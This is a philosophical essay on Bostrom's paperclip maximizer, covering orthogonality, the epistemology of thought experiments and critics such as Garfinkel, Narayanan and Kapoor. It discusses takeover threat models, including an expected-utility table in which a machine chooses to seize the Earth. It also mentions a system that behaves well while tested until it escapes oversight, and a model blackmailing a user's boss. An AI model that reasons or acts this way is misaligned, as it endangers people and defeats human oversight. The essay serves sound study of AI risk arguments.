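Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that there are moral truths. Petersen starts with the vagueness of the paperclip goal. It is unclear whether staples count as paperclips, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it would snap in use. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, it would be hard to make paperclips on a planet with no people and no paper, and the machine is much less threatening. Programmers could not answer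 every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

Petersen traces the argument that nothing can learn a final goal back to Hume. If a machine revises its goal to meet some standard, meeting that standard was its real goal all along. If it has no standard, the revision is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen suggests that coherence can be the standard, because it is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. The machine would adjust its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together.

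Coherence alone does not make an agent good, and Petersen accepts that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. He therefore adds that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Software can copy and divide itself so easily that he sees no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor, so he concludes that the machine will treat its successors as part of one continuing project. Petersen then extends the project back to the machine's designers, who wanted useful paperclips, and from them to everyone else. He argues that making one's goals cohere with everyone's is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

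The backward step is the weakest. A paperclip machine has a reason to look after its successors, because they will make more paperclips, but it has no such reason to follow its designers' wishes. Those wishes are good evidence of what the designers meant by "paperclip", but that matters only to a machine that is already trying to do what they meant.

Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He also allows that programmers might specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy, shape and size. If a goal that simple were enough for a superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He is a bit inclined to think it would not be, but a single possible superintelligence with such a goal would be a counterexample.

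### Possible, easy and likely

Every combination of intelligence and goals could be possible, as the orthogonality thesis holds, while some are far more common than others. Almost any combination of height and weight is possible, for example, but tall people still tend to be heavier. Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles can suggest that they are unrelated in practice, but a graph of people's heights and weights also has its axes at right angles.

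People defend at least four claims under the name of orthogonality, and they are not equally strong.

| Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence that wants only paperclips is possible in principle | A contradiction between being superintelligent and having that goal |
| Wanting paperclips need not make a mind less capable than being paid to make them | A handicap that comes with the goal, such as having to avoid reflection |
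| Engineers could give a superintelligence this goal as easily as a good one | Some goals being easier to install than others |
| A superintelligence is as likely to end up with this goal as with a good one | Training or competition that favours some goals |

The counterexample supports only the claim about possibility. Yudkowsky also defends the claim about capability, which he calls the strong form of the thesis. Bostrom's 2012 footnote makes clear that he does not defend the claim about engineers. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, criticizes people for defending the theoretical possibility and then writing as if they had shown a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, or even that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated. The criticism is fair whenever someone offers the paperclip story as evidence of what will probably happen.

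If the stronger claims are false, that isn't necessarily good news. Yudkowsky reports that Christiano sees a significant probability that only certain goals can survive reflection in a powerful machine, and that goals friendly to people may not be among them.

Some recent critics accept that a paperclip maximizer is possible but reject the idea that we should expect one by default. They argue that a machine's idea of a paperclip belongs to an everyday picture of the world, so the machine would have to keep translating its goal as its understanding of physics changed. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have to do this, and over time they would outcompete it. Human drives have changed in a similar way, from exploring the next valley to building space telescopes. The critics conclude that humanity's likely successor is a mind that wants to become more capable, but nothing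 in their argument implies that it would care about us.

The argument depends on competition. A paperclip machine that gained an unbeatable lead early could keep its goal, although the critics reply that holding such a lead forever would require constant thought. The size of the burden is also uncertain. A machine that needed more intelligence to make paperclips would have good reason to acquire it, and might lose very little by treating intelligence as a means.

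Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, attacks the separation of intelligence from values more directly. He argues that the two evolved together in living things, because values determine what is worth noticing. An agent without values would have to examine every possible course of action. Chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences to consider, and the real world has far more. Heylighen says language models avoid this problem by learning from human writing which next steps are plausible, and that they absorb human values in the process, so a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose feeding people into it.

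Heylighen makes a good case that an intelligent agent needs some way of telling what is relevant, but it doesn't follow that the agent needs good values. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, and they guide their search by estimating which positions lead to winning. The people whom Yudkowsky's alien pays would also keep their sense of what is relevant, and they would use it to make paperclips. If Heylighen is right about the amount of computation, he has a reason to think that nobody will build a machine with a single rigid goal, but such a machine would still be logically possible.

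His claim about language models is also less certain than he suggests. He writes that unethical continuations are so improbable that a model will not produce them. But elsewhere in the same paper, he warns that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and that developers need guardrails to prevent this. Those guardrails would be unnecessary if human writing had already given the model values that ruled out such steps.

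## The view that the story teaches something the premises do not

Well-known opponents of Norton think that imagining a case can do something that listing premises cannot. If they are right, Bostrom's story may give readers something that the six premises do not. These opponents were writing about science and mathematics, so applying their ideas to the story goes beyond what they claimed.

### Galileo's falling stones

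Much of the dispute is about a passage in Galileo's *Discorsi* of 1638. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, in proportion to their weight. Galileo supposes that a large stone falls with eight degrees of speed and a smaller one with four, and asks what happens if we join them. The slower stone should hold the faster one back, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule it should fall at more than eight. It can't do both, so we can tell that the rule is false without doing an experiment.

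Many people take a further step and conclude that all bodies fall at the same speed. Picha (2011), in *How to Reconstruct a Thought Experiment*, sets out how Norton turns this step into an argument. Write v(w) for the speed at which a body of weight w falls. The premises are:

- Speed depends only on weight.
- A heavier body never falls more slowly than a lighter one.
- If two bodies would fall at different speeds, then joined together they fall at a speed in between.

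Suppose a light body of weight L falls more slowly than a heavy one of weight H. By the third premise, v(L + H) < v(H). But L + H is greater than H, so by the second premise v(L + H) ≥ v(H). This contradiction shows, without any mention of stones, that no two bodies fall at different speeds.

It also shows what is wrong with the further step. The first premise is false for Galileo's stones because they fall through air, where shape and size also affect how fast they fall. Norton thinks the step holds at best in special cases, such as heavy, compact objects in a very thin medium. He says it looks more like "a clumsy fudge or a stumble" than a glimpse of a law of nature.

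El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, points out that Galileo restricted the thought experiment to bodies of the same material, a detail philosophers usually ignore. Galileo had already used it around 1590, in an unpublished manuscript, when he still believed that bodies of denser material fall faster. He therefore used it in defending two incompatible theories. El Skaf concludes that its purpose was only to rule out a body's total weight as a cause of differences in speed.

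### Seeing a law of nature

James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, argues that people who follow Galileo's thought experiment see, though not with their eyes, that all bodies fall at the same rate, rather than inferring it. Galileo's theory replaces Aristotle's without any new observation, and the result isn't a truth of logic. Red things might have fallen faster than blue ones, and Galileo's reasoning could not have refuted that, because sticking two red things together doesn't make a redder one.

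Brown compares this to the mathematician Kurt Gödel's view that we have something like a perception of mathematical objects. If laws of nature are also abstract objects, perhaps we can perceive some of them in the same way. Brown accepts that such perceptions can be wrong and that the burden of proof is on him.

Norton replies that we know a lot about when eyesight fails. For example, we see less well in weak light and judge depth poorly with one eye covered. We know nothing comparable about perceiving laws, so we couldn't tell a true perception from a false one. Galileo's manuscript strengthens this reply. He presumably saw whatever there was to see in his own thought experiment, yet he still had the wrong theory in 1590.

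Brown's account does not help much with the paperclip maximizer. He thinks only a few thought experiments reveal laws, and it would be surprising if Bostrom's few sentences revealed one about how superintelligences behave.

But Brown makes a second point that doesn't depend on perceiving laws. Suppose that whenever we judge one person to be bigger than another, the bigger person turns out to have more molecules. It wouldn't follow that we judge size by counting molecules. Similarly, Norton can rewrite every thought experiment as an argument, but that doesn't prove that readers go through the argument. This leaves open whether a story helps people understand something in another way.

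### What the imagination rules out

Tamar Szabó Gendler argues in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998) that thinking about particular things in an imagined scenario can justify conclusions that a straightforward argument from the same information could not.

In Picha's account of her reasoning, she reduces Galileo's case to two premises, that joined bodies fall at an intermediate speed and that their weights add up. It follows that speed is not proportional to weight. But a stubborn Aristotelian could avoid this conclusion by saying that joined bodies have no definite speed, or no definite weight. He could also say that stones merely tied together are still two bodies, so their weights average out as their speeds do, and that weights and speeds both add up only when the stones become one body. Or he could say that the weights and speeds depend on how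 firmly the stones are joined.

The written argument needs more premises to block these replies, such as that joined bodies always have a definite speed and weight, and that it makes no physical difference whether we count something as one body or two. Philosophers could argue about these premises for a long time, but someone who imagines two stones and a piece of string dismisses the Aristotelian's replies at once. Gendler thinks that person is justified.

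Norton agrees that thought experiments can lead people to revise their concepts, but he thinks arguments can do this just as well. Mathematicians once assumed that every property defines a set. Bertrand Russell asked about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself exactly when it is not. This contradiction forced mathematicians to abandon the assumption without the help of a story. Norton also asks why we should trust imagination if it contributes something beyond argument. Picha sides with Norton, and thinks that Gendler's version of the argument leaves out too much and that a fuller version justifies the conclusion as well as the thought experiment about the stones does.

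Gendler is surely right that imagining the stones takes less effort, but it is less clear that imagining them provides more justification. Anyone who dismisses the Aristotelian's replies presumably relies on a lifetime's experience of things tied together, and an argument can include that experience as a premise.

### Reasoning with a model

Nancy Nersessian's paper *In the Theoretician's Laboratory* (2023, first published in the early 1990s) treats thought experiments as a way of reasoning with mental models. She discusses only science, but believes her account has implications for thought experiments in general.

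Norton illustrates mental models with an example adapted from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. When told that a fork is to the left of a plate and a knife is to the plate's right, most people picture the row and see that the fork is to the left of the knife, though they were not told this. Norton replies that the picture is a template with three places that any three objects can fill, and that rules of logic are templates too. He can therefore accept that people reason with models and still count this reasoning as argument.

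Stuart (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction and the Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, finds a serious tension between Norton's view of thought experiments and his theory of induction. Stuart proposes revising the view to allow thought experiments to give us knowledge in more than one way. If he is right, there may be no single answer to what a story adds to its premises. The paperclip story has at least five features that could count as additions, and each might be evidence for the conclusion, an aid to finding or understanding the argument, or only a means of persuasion.

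### All the premises in one machine

Suppose someone says that Ann is older than Bea, Bea is older than Cal, and Cal is older than Ann. Any two of these statements could be true together, but not all three. Someone who considers them one at a time may not notice the problem, but will soon see it when trying to put the three people in order of age.

The six premises could have a similar fault. A machine might be able to be superintelligent, to want only paperclips, or to defeat everyone, but not all three at once. Bostrom describes a single machine that fits all six premises, with no obvious contradiction. Logicians prove that a set of statements is consistent in much the same way, by describing a structure in which they are all true.

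This is weak evidence, because Bostrom's few sentences leave out most of what Cooper's test for possibility requires us to check. It bears mainly on the conclusion that such a machine is possible. For the conclusion that the machine would cause a catastrophe, it only removes an objection, by giving some reason to think that the six premises are consistent. An argument from inconsistent premises is valid but worthless, because such premises imply everything.

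Norton could answer that this is another argument: the premises are all true in a coherent case, so they are consistent. That seems correct. But the six premises don't include the claim that the case is coherent, so the story does add something to them, even if an argument could contain everything it adds.

### Harm without malice

None of the six premises mentions hatred, cruelty or a wish to hurt anyone, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the machine having any of these. But a reader who assumes that only a hostile machine could be dangerous might not notice that the list leaves them out, and might keep the assumption. That is harder to do after hearing about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

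The trivial goal helps readers understand the argument, but it isn't evidence that harm can happen without malice. We have much better evidence of that from real life, such as builders who drain a marsh and harm the frogs without having anything against them. The reader still has to decide whether people would be in the frogs' position, and the triviality of the goal doesn't help answer that question.

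Part of the story's effect is persuasion. Losing everything for the sake of office supplies seems insulting as well as terrible, and the insult makes the story memorable. On Norton's view, the paperclips matter no more than the stones in Galileo's thought experiment, which could as well have been a brick and a pebble.

### Why no number is enough

If a machine wants as many paperclips as possible, it prefers n + 1 paperclips to n for every number n, so no number is enough. Norton could say that the argument already contains this point, since it is part of what the Goal premise means.

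People can accept the words without taking in the point, however. Brown has an example from arithmetic that shows how a picture can help. The theorem is that

1 + 2 + 3 + … + n = n<sup>2</sup>/2 + n/2.

A staircase of small squares has one square in the first column, two in the second, and so on up to n. A diagonal line divides the staircase into half of an n-by-n square, with area n<sup>2</sup>/2, and n half-squares, with total area n/2. The number of small squares is therefore n<sup>2</sup>/2 + n/2. The usual proof of this formula is by induction, which shows that if it is true for one number, it is true for the next. When Brown asks audiences of mathematicians whether they see induction in the picture, about half say yes and the other half insist they don't. He takes the picture to be conclusive evidence in its own right.

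Bostrom's sequence of the Earth and then more and more of space may work like Brown's picture for readers who would pass over the phrase "as many as possible". But unlike the picture, it can also mislead them. Imagine a machine that gives n paperclips the value

u(n) = 1 − 1/2<sup>n</sup>.

A machine could value each paperclip half as much as the one before. It would always prefer more, so no number would be enough. But once it had ten, all the paperclips it could ever add would be worth only 1/1024 of the total possible value. It would refuse any plan with more than a 1 in 1024 chance of leaving it with none, and a war against humanity might well be such a plan. It might still expand if it could do so safely. The story encourages readers to imagine a machine that values the billionth paperclip as much as the first, which is a further assumption. The story helps people see that the goal has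 no stopping point, but it is not evidence that the machine would take whatever risks were needed to get more.

### Other goals in the same place

The story works with other goals in place of paperclips, as the examples of pi and sand showed. This suits Norton's view best. He thinks people can use thought experiments reliably because they follow a fixed pattern whose content can vary.

We can know the pattern of an argument without knowing which cases it works for. Brown shows this with Galileo's case. Galileo's reasoning would also refute the theory that bodies fall faster the greater their volume, because volumes add up when we join two bodies. It would not work for temperature, since joining two bodies at 50 degrees doesn't make one body at 100. Someone who had learned the pattern only from stones and their weights might not realise that the quantity has to add up.

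The paperclip pattern works for goals that are best served by taking more and more matter and energy. Putting another goal into the story can suggest a new argument, but a reader who doesn't know about this limit may mistake the suggestion for the argument itself. She still needs to show, from facts about the new goal, that something like the Convergence premise is true of it.

### Premises that readers find for themselves

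People who hear the story tend to ask why someone doesn't unplug the machine, or why the machine doesn't just buy the steel. The first question leads to the Power premise, and the second to the gap between gaining resources and taking them by force. A reader who starts with a finished list of premises may never ask either question.

Lombrozo, in *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life*, describes how people gain new insight without observing anything new, for example by explaining something to themselves. She argues that we can restate such insights as explicit arguments. This account fits the paperclip story, which helps a reader find the Power premise. But the reader needs some other reason to believe the premise, and Norton could say that this reason is what justifies the conclusion.

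Someone who agreed with Gendler might go further and suggest that imagining the machine justifies readers in ignoring some possibilities the written argument leaves open. For example, the machine might count only paperclips made on its owner's land, or only those made this year. Readers who imagine the machine hardly ever think of these possibilities, just as people who imagine Galileo's stones don't wonder whether tied stones have a definite weight.

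This is much less convincing for the machine than for the stones, because nobody has any experience of superintelligence. The possibilities are not silly either, since a careful engineer might build in such limits on purpose. Even with the stones, many of Galileo's readers add, without noticing, the premise that speed depends only on weight, which is false in air.

Stories can also hide a premise for a long time. Brown retells a thought experiment from the Roman poet Lucretius. If space had an edge, we could throw a spear at it. Either the spear would fly on, or something beyond the edge would stop it. Lucretius concludes that space has no edge and must be infinite. The hidden premise is that a finite space must have an edge. A circle is an exception, because it has a finite length but no ends. The paperclip story may likewise help readers find some premises while making others harder to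 notice.

### Learning a framework from an example

According to Norton, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn held in 1964 that scientists can learn from a thought experiment without new data because they are learning about their own concepts. One of Galileo's thought experiments, for example, forced Aristotelians to distinguish a body's average speed from its speed at an instant.

A broader idea of Kuhn's fits the paperclip story better. In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he described how physics students may know Newton's laws by heart and still be unable to solve the problems at the end of the chapter. They learn by working through examples, such as a pendulum or a ball on a slope, until they can see a new problem as similar to one they have already solved. Kuhn thought this ability was a kind of knowledge, even though it isn't another rule.

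The paperclip story can work as an example of this kind, though Kuhn does not make the comparison. Someone who knows the story may look at a website that keeps people watching regardless of the harm, or a company that cares only about sales, and see another paperclip maximizer. She has learned to find the quantity an agent is trying to increase, suppose that the agent will do whatever increases it most, and work out what happens. Norton could write this method down as a template, but many readers will pick it up without seeing the template.

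The Goal and Pursuit premises contain most of the framework, but the story presents it simply as a description of the machine. Two people can argue about whether anyone would be foolish enough to build the machine, and whether the army could stop it, while both assume that an advanced AI must be maximizing something. Physics students can test what they have learned by timing a real pendulum, but nobody can run a similar test on a superintelligent paperclip machine. Some critics think the framework is the wrong one for AI. A reader who learned it from the story may not realise that she has accepted a framework.

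## The view that the story misleads

Critics of the paperclip story think it depends on assumptions that most readers never examine, so readers may absorb a bad framework without noticing. A second criticism, which draws on experimental psychology, is that a vivid and detailed story can seem more probable than it is. This would be a problem even if every assumption were explicit.

### Dennett's knobs

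The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 for a story that provokes a strong conviction. He was criticising John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle expected readers to agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and to conclude the same about a computer running a program. In a passage reprinted in *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, Dennett wrote that an intuition pump is typically "a persuader or pedagogical tool", not an engine of discovery, and that Searle's was misleading.

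Dennett did not mean "intuition pump" as an insult. In *Intuition Pumps*, he counts Plato's cave as an example and describes all the great and influential philosophy as "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid". Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, note that critics sometimes mistake Dennett for someone who dismisses intuition.

Dennett took his method of checking an intuition pump from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who advised people to treat the story as a tool with many settings and "turn all the knobs". If a small change reverses the reader's verdict, the setting matters. For example, Hofstadter thought Searle's phrase "bits of paper" made readers picture a program far smaller than one that could hold a conversation. A simplification may just remove irrelevant complications, but if it produces the intuition, Dennett and Hofstadter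 wrote, "we should mistrust the conclusions we are invited to draw".

Dennett changes a story's details to test whether people still believe its conclusion, whereas Norton changes them to test whether the conclusion still follows. If the machine made insulin instead of paperclips, the argument would be just as strong, but some readers might find the outcome harder to believe because insulin is useful.

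Dennett also had a rule of thumb that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality. He saw no point, for example, in asking whether a cow could give birth to a shark. The paperclip machine is less far-fetched, since it breaks no known law of nature, but it differs from existing technology in several ways at once.

### What the story takes for granted

The story's outcome depends on at least five assumptions: the machine has one fixed final goal, the goal has no upper limit, the machine maximizes consistently, it has no rivals, and nobody corrects its goal in time. Bostrom varied one of these himself in 2014, when he considered a limit of a million paperclips. Critics have had more to say about the lack of rivals and correction, which are harder to notice because neither is stated in the story.

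In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (July 2020), an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, Garfinkel objects that the classic arguments for AI risk usually assume a particular history of AI. He was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. He calls this history the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he borrows from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI systems do only narrow jobs for years and change the world fairly little. Then, perhaps within a month or even a day, a single system appears that is about as capable as a person in most respects, and it soon becomes far more capable.

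Garfinkel gives more weight to a smoother history, because technology has usually developed that way. In it, AI systems learn to do more tasks each year, and individual systems gradually become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, many others exist, some already superintelligent in particular fields. He could not recall any passage in *Superintelligence* that compared the two histories.

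The story changes a good deal if many machines have roughly equal ability. Suppose a hundred companies each own such a machine, and one machine starts seizing the world's steel to make paperclips. The other ninety-nine companies need steel too, and their machines can help them defend it. The outcome is then hard to guess. People might still lose, since many machines could disempower humanity together, as Carlsmith allows, but the six premises do not describe how.

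The smoother history also makes it more likely that someone would correct a bad goal in time. Garfinkel's example is a robot that developers train in simulation to clean houses. If they reward it only for reducing dust, it may throw out dusty valuables and rip open couch cushions to get at the dust inside. Nobody would want to use this robot, or would keep improving it until it was superintelligent. The developers would first need a better way to convey what they wanted, such as letting the robot learn from people's feedback.

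Garfinkel concludes that giving a system sensible goals and making it more capable are largely the same project. In the paperclip story they are separate, because the machine becomes far more intelligent while its goal stays the same.

His account also casts doubt on the idea that a machine would consistently maximize one goal. We can describe a thermostat as trying to keep a room at a steady temperature, but this is only a convenient summary of what a metal strip does as it warms and cools. A system that learns from rewards starts out behaving almost at random, and something like a goal forms as it improves. The story instead starts with the goal and works out the behaviour from it. If the goal is only our summary of past behaviour, we can't safely assume that the machine will pursue it without limit.

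Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, discuss the paperclip maximizer in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the fear of a machine that catastrophically misinterprets its orders relies on "dubious assumptions about how technology is deployed in the real world". They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and people would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Since a system has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones, one that lacked common sense would never be given access to the world's resources.

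This is a good objection to the factory version as a forecast, but it assumes that organisations test their systems well. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis. They mention the tool to explain why people are slow to adopt complex models where safety matters, but it is also an example of a system that passed its early tests and then failed where lives were at stake.

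A machine that recognised a test would be harder to catch, because it could behave well until it no longer needed anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem. They point out that testers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception. They reject the idea of a superintelligence that could easily defeat all such efforts, so this part of the disagreement is about Power.

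Garfinkel concedes that his objection is weaker where bad behaviour is hard to see. A torn couch is obvious, but the flaws in an AI system's plan for a city might not be. Developers might learn enough about conveying goals to build a system whose plans look sensible, but not enough to prevent serious flaws in them. The dusty house example also doesn't address a concern he mentions among researchers, that a system may come out of training with a goal its developers did not intend, as in Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story.

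Garfinkel objects to Bostrom's examples of over-literal machines because he cannot find anything in AI development that corresponds to them. If developers trained a system on people's responses to requests, or on ratings of its own responses, they would presumably be rewarding common sense. He still rejects the common objection that a superintelligence would know better than to make paperclips.

He also warns against predicting a technology from the range of its possible designs. Suppose an airliner has 100 windows, each either open or closed. Engineers choose the only one of the 2<sup>100</sup> combinations that has every window closed. Similarly, even if most possible goals would be disastrous in a superintelligence, we would still need to know how developers arrive at the goals of real systems.

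Apart from the point about rivals, most of these objections don't affect the conditional conclusion. That conclusion assumes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and Garfinkel, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly give reasons to doubt that anyone would build one. Their objections matter for the default conclusion. The story misleads readers if it shows them what such a machine would do and leaves them believing that people are likely to build something similar.

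### Why details can make a story seem likelier

Adding an event to a story can never make the whole story more probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B),

because whenever both happen, B happens. People often judge otherwise, and psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students had to choose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, but 85 per cent chose it.

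Some psychologists have argued that people answer this way because of how they understand the words. They might, for instance, take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with forecasts are less open to this objection, because each participant saw only one version of the event. In April 1982 they asked 245 undergraduates about the following year. Half estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in which more than 1000 people drown. The others estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that causes such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood.

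People with forecasting experience also made the error. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group put the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 per cent. Another group put the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations at 0.47 per cent.

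The extra event seems to have this effect because it supplies a cause. In another experiment, 58 per cent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman gave the age to a second, unrelated man, the figure fell to 29 per cent.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about John P., a mild-mannered businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When the list included his having killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked that above his being a drug addict. When it instead included his having killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 per cent did. The paperclip goal similarly supplies a motive for destroying humanity, which might otherwise seem a strange thing for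 a machine to do.

But the match is imperfect. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it explains the action, isn't obvious, and seems fairly likely in itself. The paperclip goal explains the catastrophe and isn't obvious, but hardly anyone thinks a superintelligence is likely to have it. The factory version may come closer to meeting the third condition, since a factory owner might well tell a machine to make more paperclips.

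Even imagining an event may raise people's estimates of how likely it is. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, reported two experiments, the first with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning were more likely to predict that candidate's victory. Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event more likely when they find it easier to imagine.

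None of these experiments used a story about AI, so they support the complaint about the paperclip story only by analogy. They do show that a story's form can make it feel plausible. Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn that scenarios can be highly misleading as the main way of judging probabilities. The paperclip story could therefore be a reasonable aid in considering the possibility conclusion but a bad guide to the default conclusion.

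### What defenders can reply

A defender can accept much of the first complaint and write the assumptions down. A critic who objects to the assumption of consistent maximizing can then reject Pursuit, and one who expects the AI to have rivals can reject Convergence or Power. The default conclusion also needs a seventh premise, that people will not notice and correct a dangerous goal while they still can. Garfinkel, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this premise, and a defender who lists it has to give evidence for it.

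This works only for people who read the list, and most people who know the story have never seen its premises. A list can also be incomplete. The list of six premises at first left out trade, and the story may help readers notice such a gap. Dennett thought that even a dubious intuition pump could be valuable by drawing attention to what is wrong with its own assumptions.

As for the second complaint, the story may be too absurd to make anyone overestimate the danger. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues report that whether imagining a disease makes it seem more or less likely depends on how easily people can imagine it. A planet of paperclips is easy to picture, but the steps that lead to it may not be. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that many machine learning researchers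 react badly to the classic arguments, partly because the thought experiments are unrealistic. He found the arguments quite convincing when he first met them, so the effect may depend on the reader.

Detail can also lower estimates when it comes with probabilities. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found in seven main and six supplementary experiments that people think an outcome less likely after learning the probabilities of the separate pathways to it. Suppose an AI catastrophe could happen in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 2 per cent. The total is 10 per cent, but someone who keeps hearing "2 per cent" may worry less than she should. The paperclip story describes a single, very improbable pathway, and readers who dismiss it may dismiss the others too.

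The remaining reply is that critics who attack the literal outcome miss the point, because Bostrom offers the story as an illustration. This is fair to Bostrom, and it answers anyone who objects only that no company would build a paperclip maximizer. It doesn't answer Garfinkel, who accepts that the thought experiments aren't meant to be realistic but says he can't identify the real danger they are supposed to illustrate. It also doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument about testing applies to any system that interprets orders too literally, whatever it makes.

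### Testing the story on readers

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign readers to get the story, the premises, both or neither. Before and after, all the readers would estimate the probability of each premise and of the default conclusion.

A change in these estimates would not by itself show that the story misleads, because a reader who thought that only a malicious machine could be dangerous ought to change her mind. Researchers could test for a definite error by adapting the flood experiment, asking some readers of the story for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe this century and others for the probability that it does so because a machine pursues a badly stated goal. If the second estimate were higher, at least one of the two would be wrong, whatever the true probabilities are.

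To test for unnoticed assumptions, the researchers could ask everyone how many advanced machines they had pictured, how quickly the machines had become powerful, and whether anyone had tried to correct them. They could also give some readers a version with rival machines, or one with ten years of smaller accidents before the disaster. The first complaint would gain support if readers of the original mostly pictured a lone machine and a sudden disaster, gave no reason for either, and were much more worried than readers of the other versions.

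The researchers should question everyone again some months later. Dennett thought that students remember philosophy's great thought experiments for years after they forget the surrounding arguments. If he was right, readers who read both the story and the premises may by then remember only the story.

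## Whether the lesson carries over from paperclips to other goals

Hardly anyone expects a paperclip maximizer to exist, so the story matters mainly if other goals would lead a superintelligence to do the same thing. Bostrom told Ford that almost any other goal would. If he is right, people can predict roughly how a superintelligence will behave without knowing its goal, and only a very careful choice of goal will make it safe. If the outcome instead depends on something unusual about the paperclip goal, the story applies only to that machine, and anyone worried about real systems has to find out what their goals are like.

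Bostrom generalises from paperclips to other goals using his instrumental convergence thesis, which covers a wide range of final goals, though he did not say how wide. A worked example shows how much can change when only the goal is different.

### One choice under three goals

The numbers in this example are invented, except for 10<sup>27</sup>, a rough figure for how many paperclips the Earth's iron would make. A machine runs a factory that will make a billion paperclips over its working life, but the factory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down before it makes any. The machine could instead try to seize the Earth straight away, with a 10 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds, it makes 10<sup>27</sup> paperclips and nobody survives. If it fails, its owners switch it off and it makes none.

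Suppose first that the machine wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one as much as the last. The factory would yield just under 10<sup>9</sup> paperclips on average, and trying to seize the Earth would yield 0.1 × 10<sup>27</sup>, or 10<sup>26</sup>. The machine therefore tries to seize the Earth, and would do so even if its chance of success were one in a billion billion.

Suppose the AI wants at least one million paperclips and doesn't care about any beyond that. Reaching the target is worth 1 and falling short is worth 0. Running the factory gives it a 99.99 per cent chance of reaching the target, while the seizure gives it a 10 per cent chance, so it runs the factory. It would attempt the seizure only if that were more than 99.99 per cent likely to succeed.

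Finally, suppose the machine wants as many paperclips as possible but also cares about people, and counts their deaths as a loss of 10<sup>30</sup> paperclips. The seizure is now worth 0.1 × (10<sup>27</sup> − 10<sup>30</sup>), or about −10<sup>29</sup> paperclips, so the machine stays in its factory.

| Goal | Running the factory | Attempting the seizure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | About 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | Seizure |
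| At least one million paperclips | 0.9999 | 0.1 | Factory |
| As many as possible, minus 10<sup>30</sup> if people die | About 10<sup>9</sup> | About −10<sup>29</sup> | Factory |

A weight on human welfare much lower than 10<sup>30</sup> would not protect anybody. If the machine counted human extinction as a loss of 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips, that loss would be a hundred billion times as large as everything its factory will ever make. Seizing the Earth would still be worth about 10<sup>26</sup> paperclips, so the machine would attempt it. This is the rapid swamping that Thorstad describes. To hold back a machine with an unlimited goal, the weight has to exceed nearly everything the machine could gain by taking the Earth, and it has to be higher still if the machine can also reach other planets.

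### What happens after a capped goal is met

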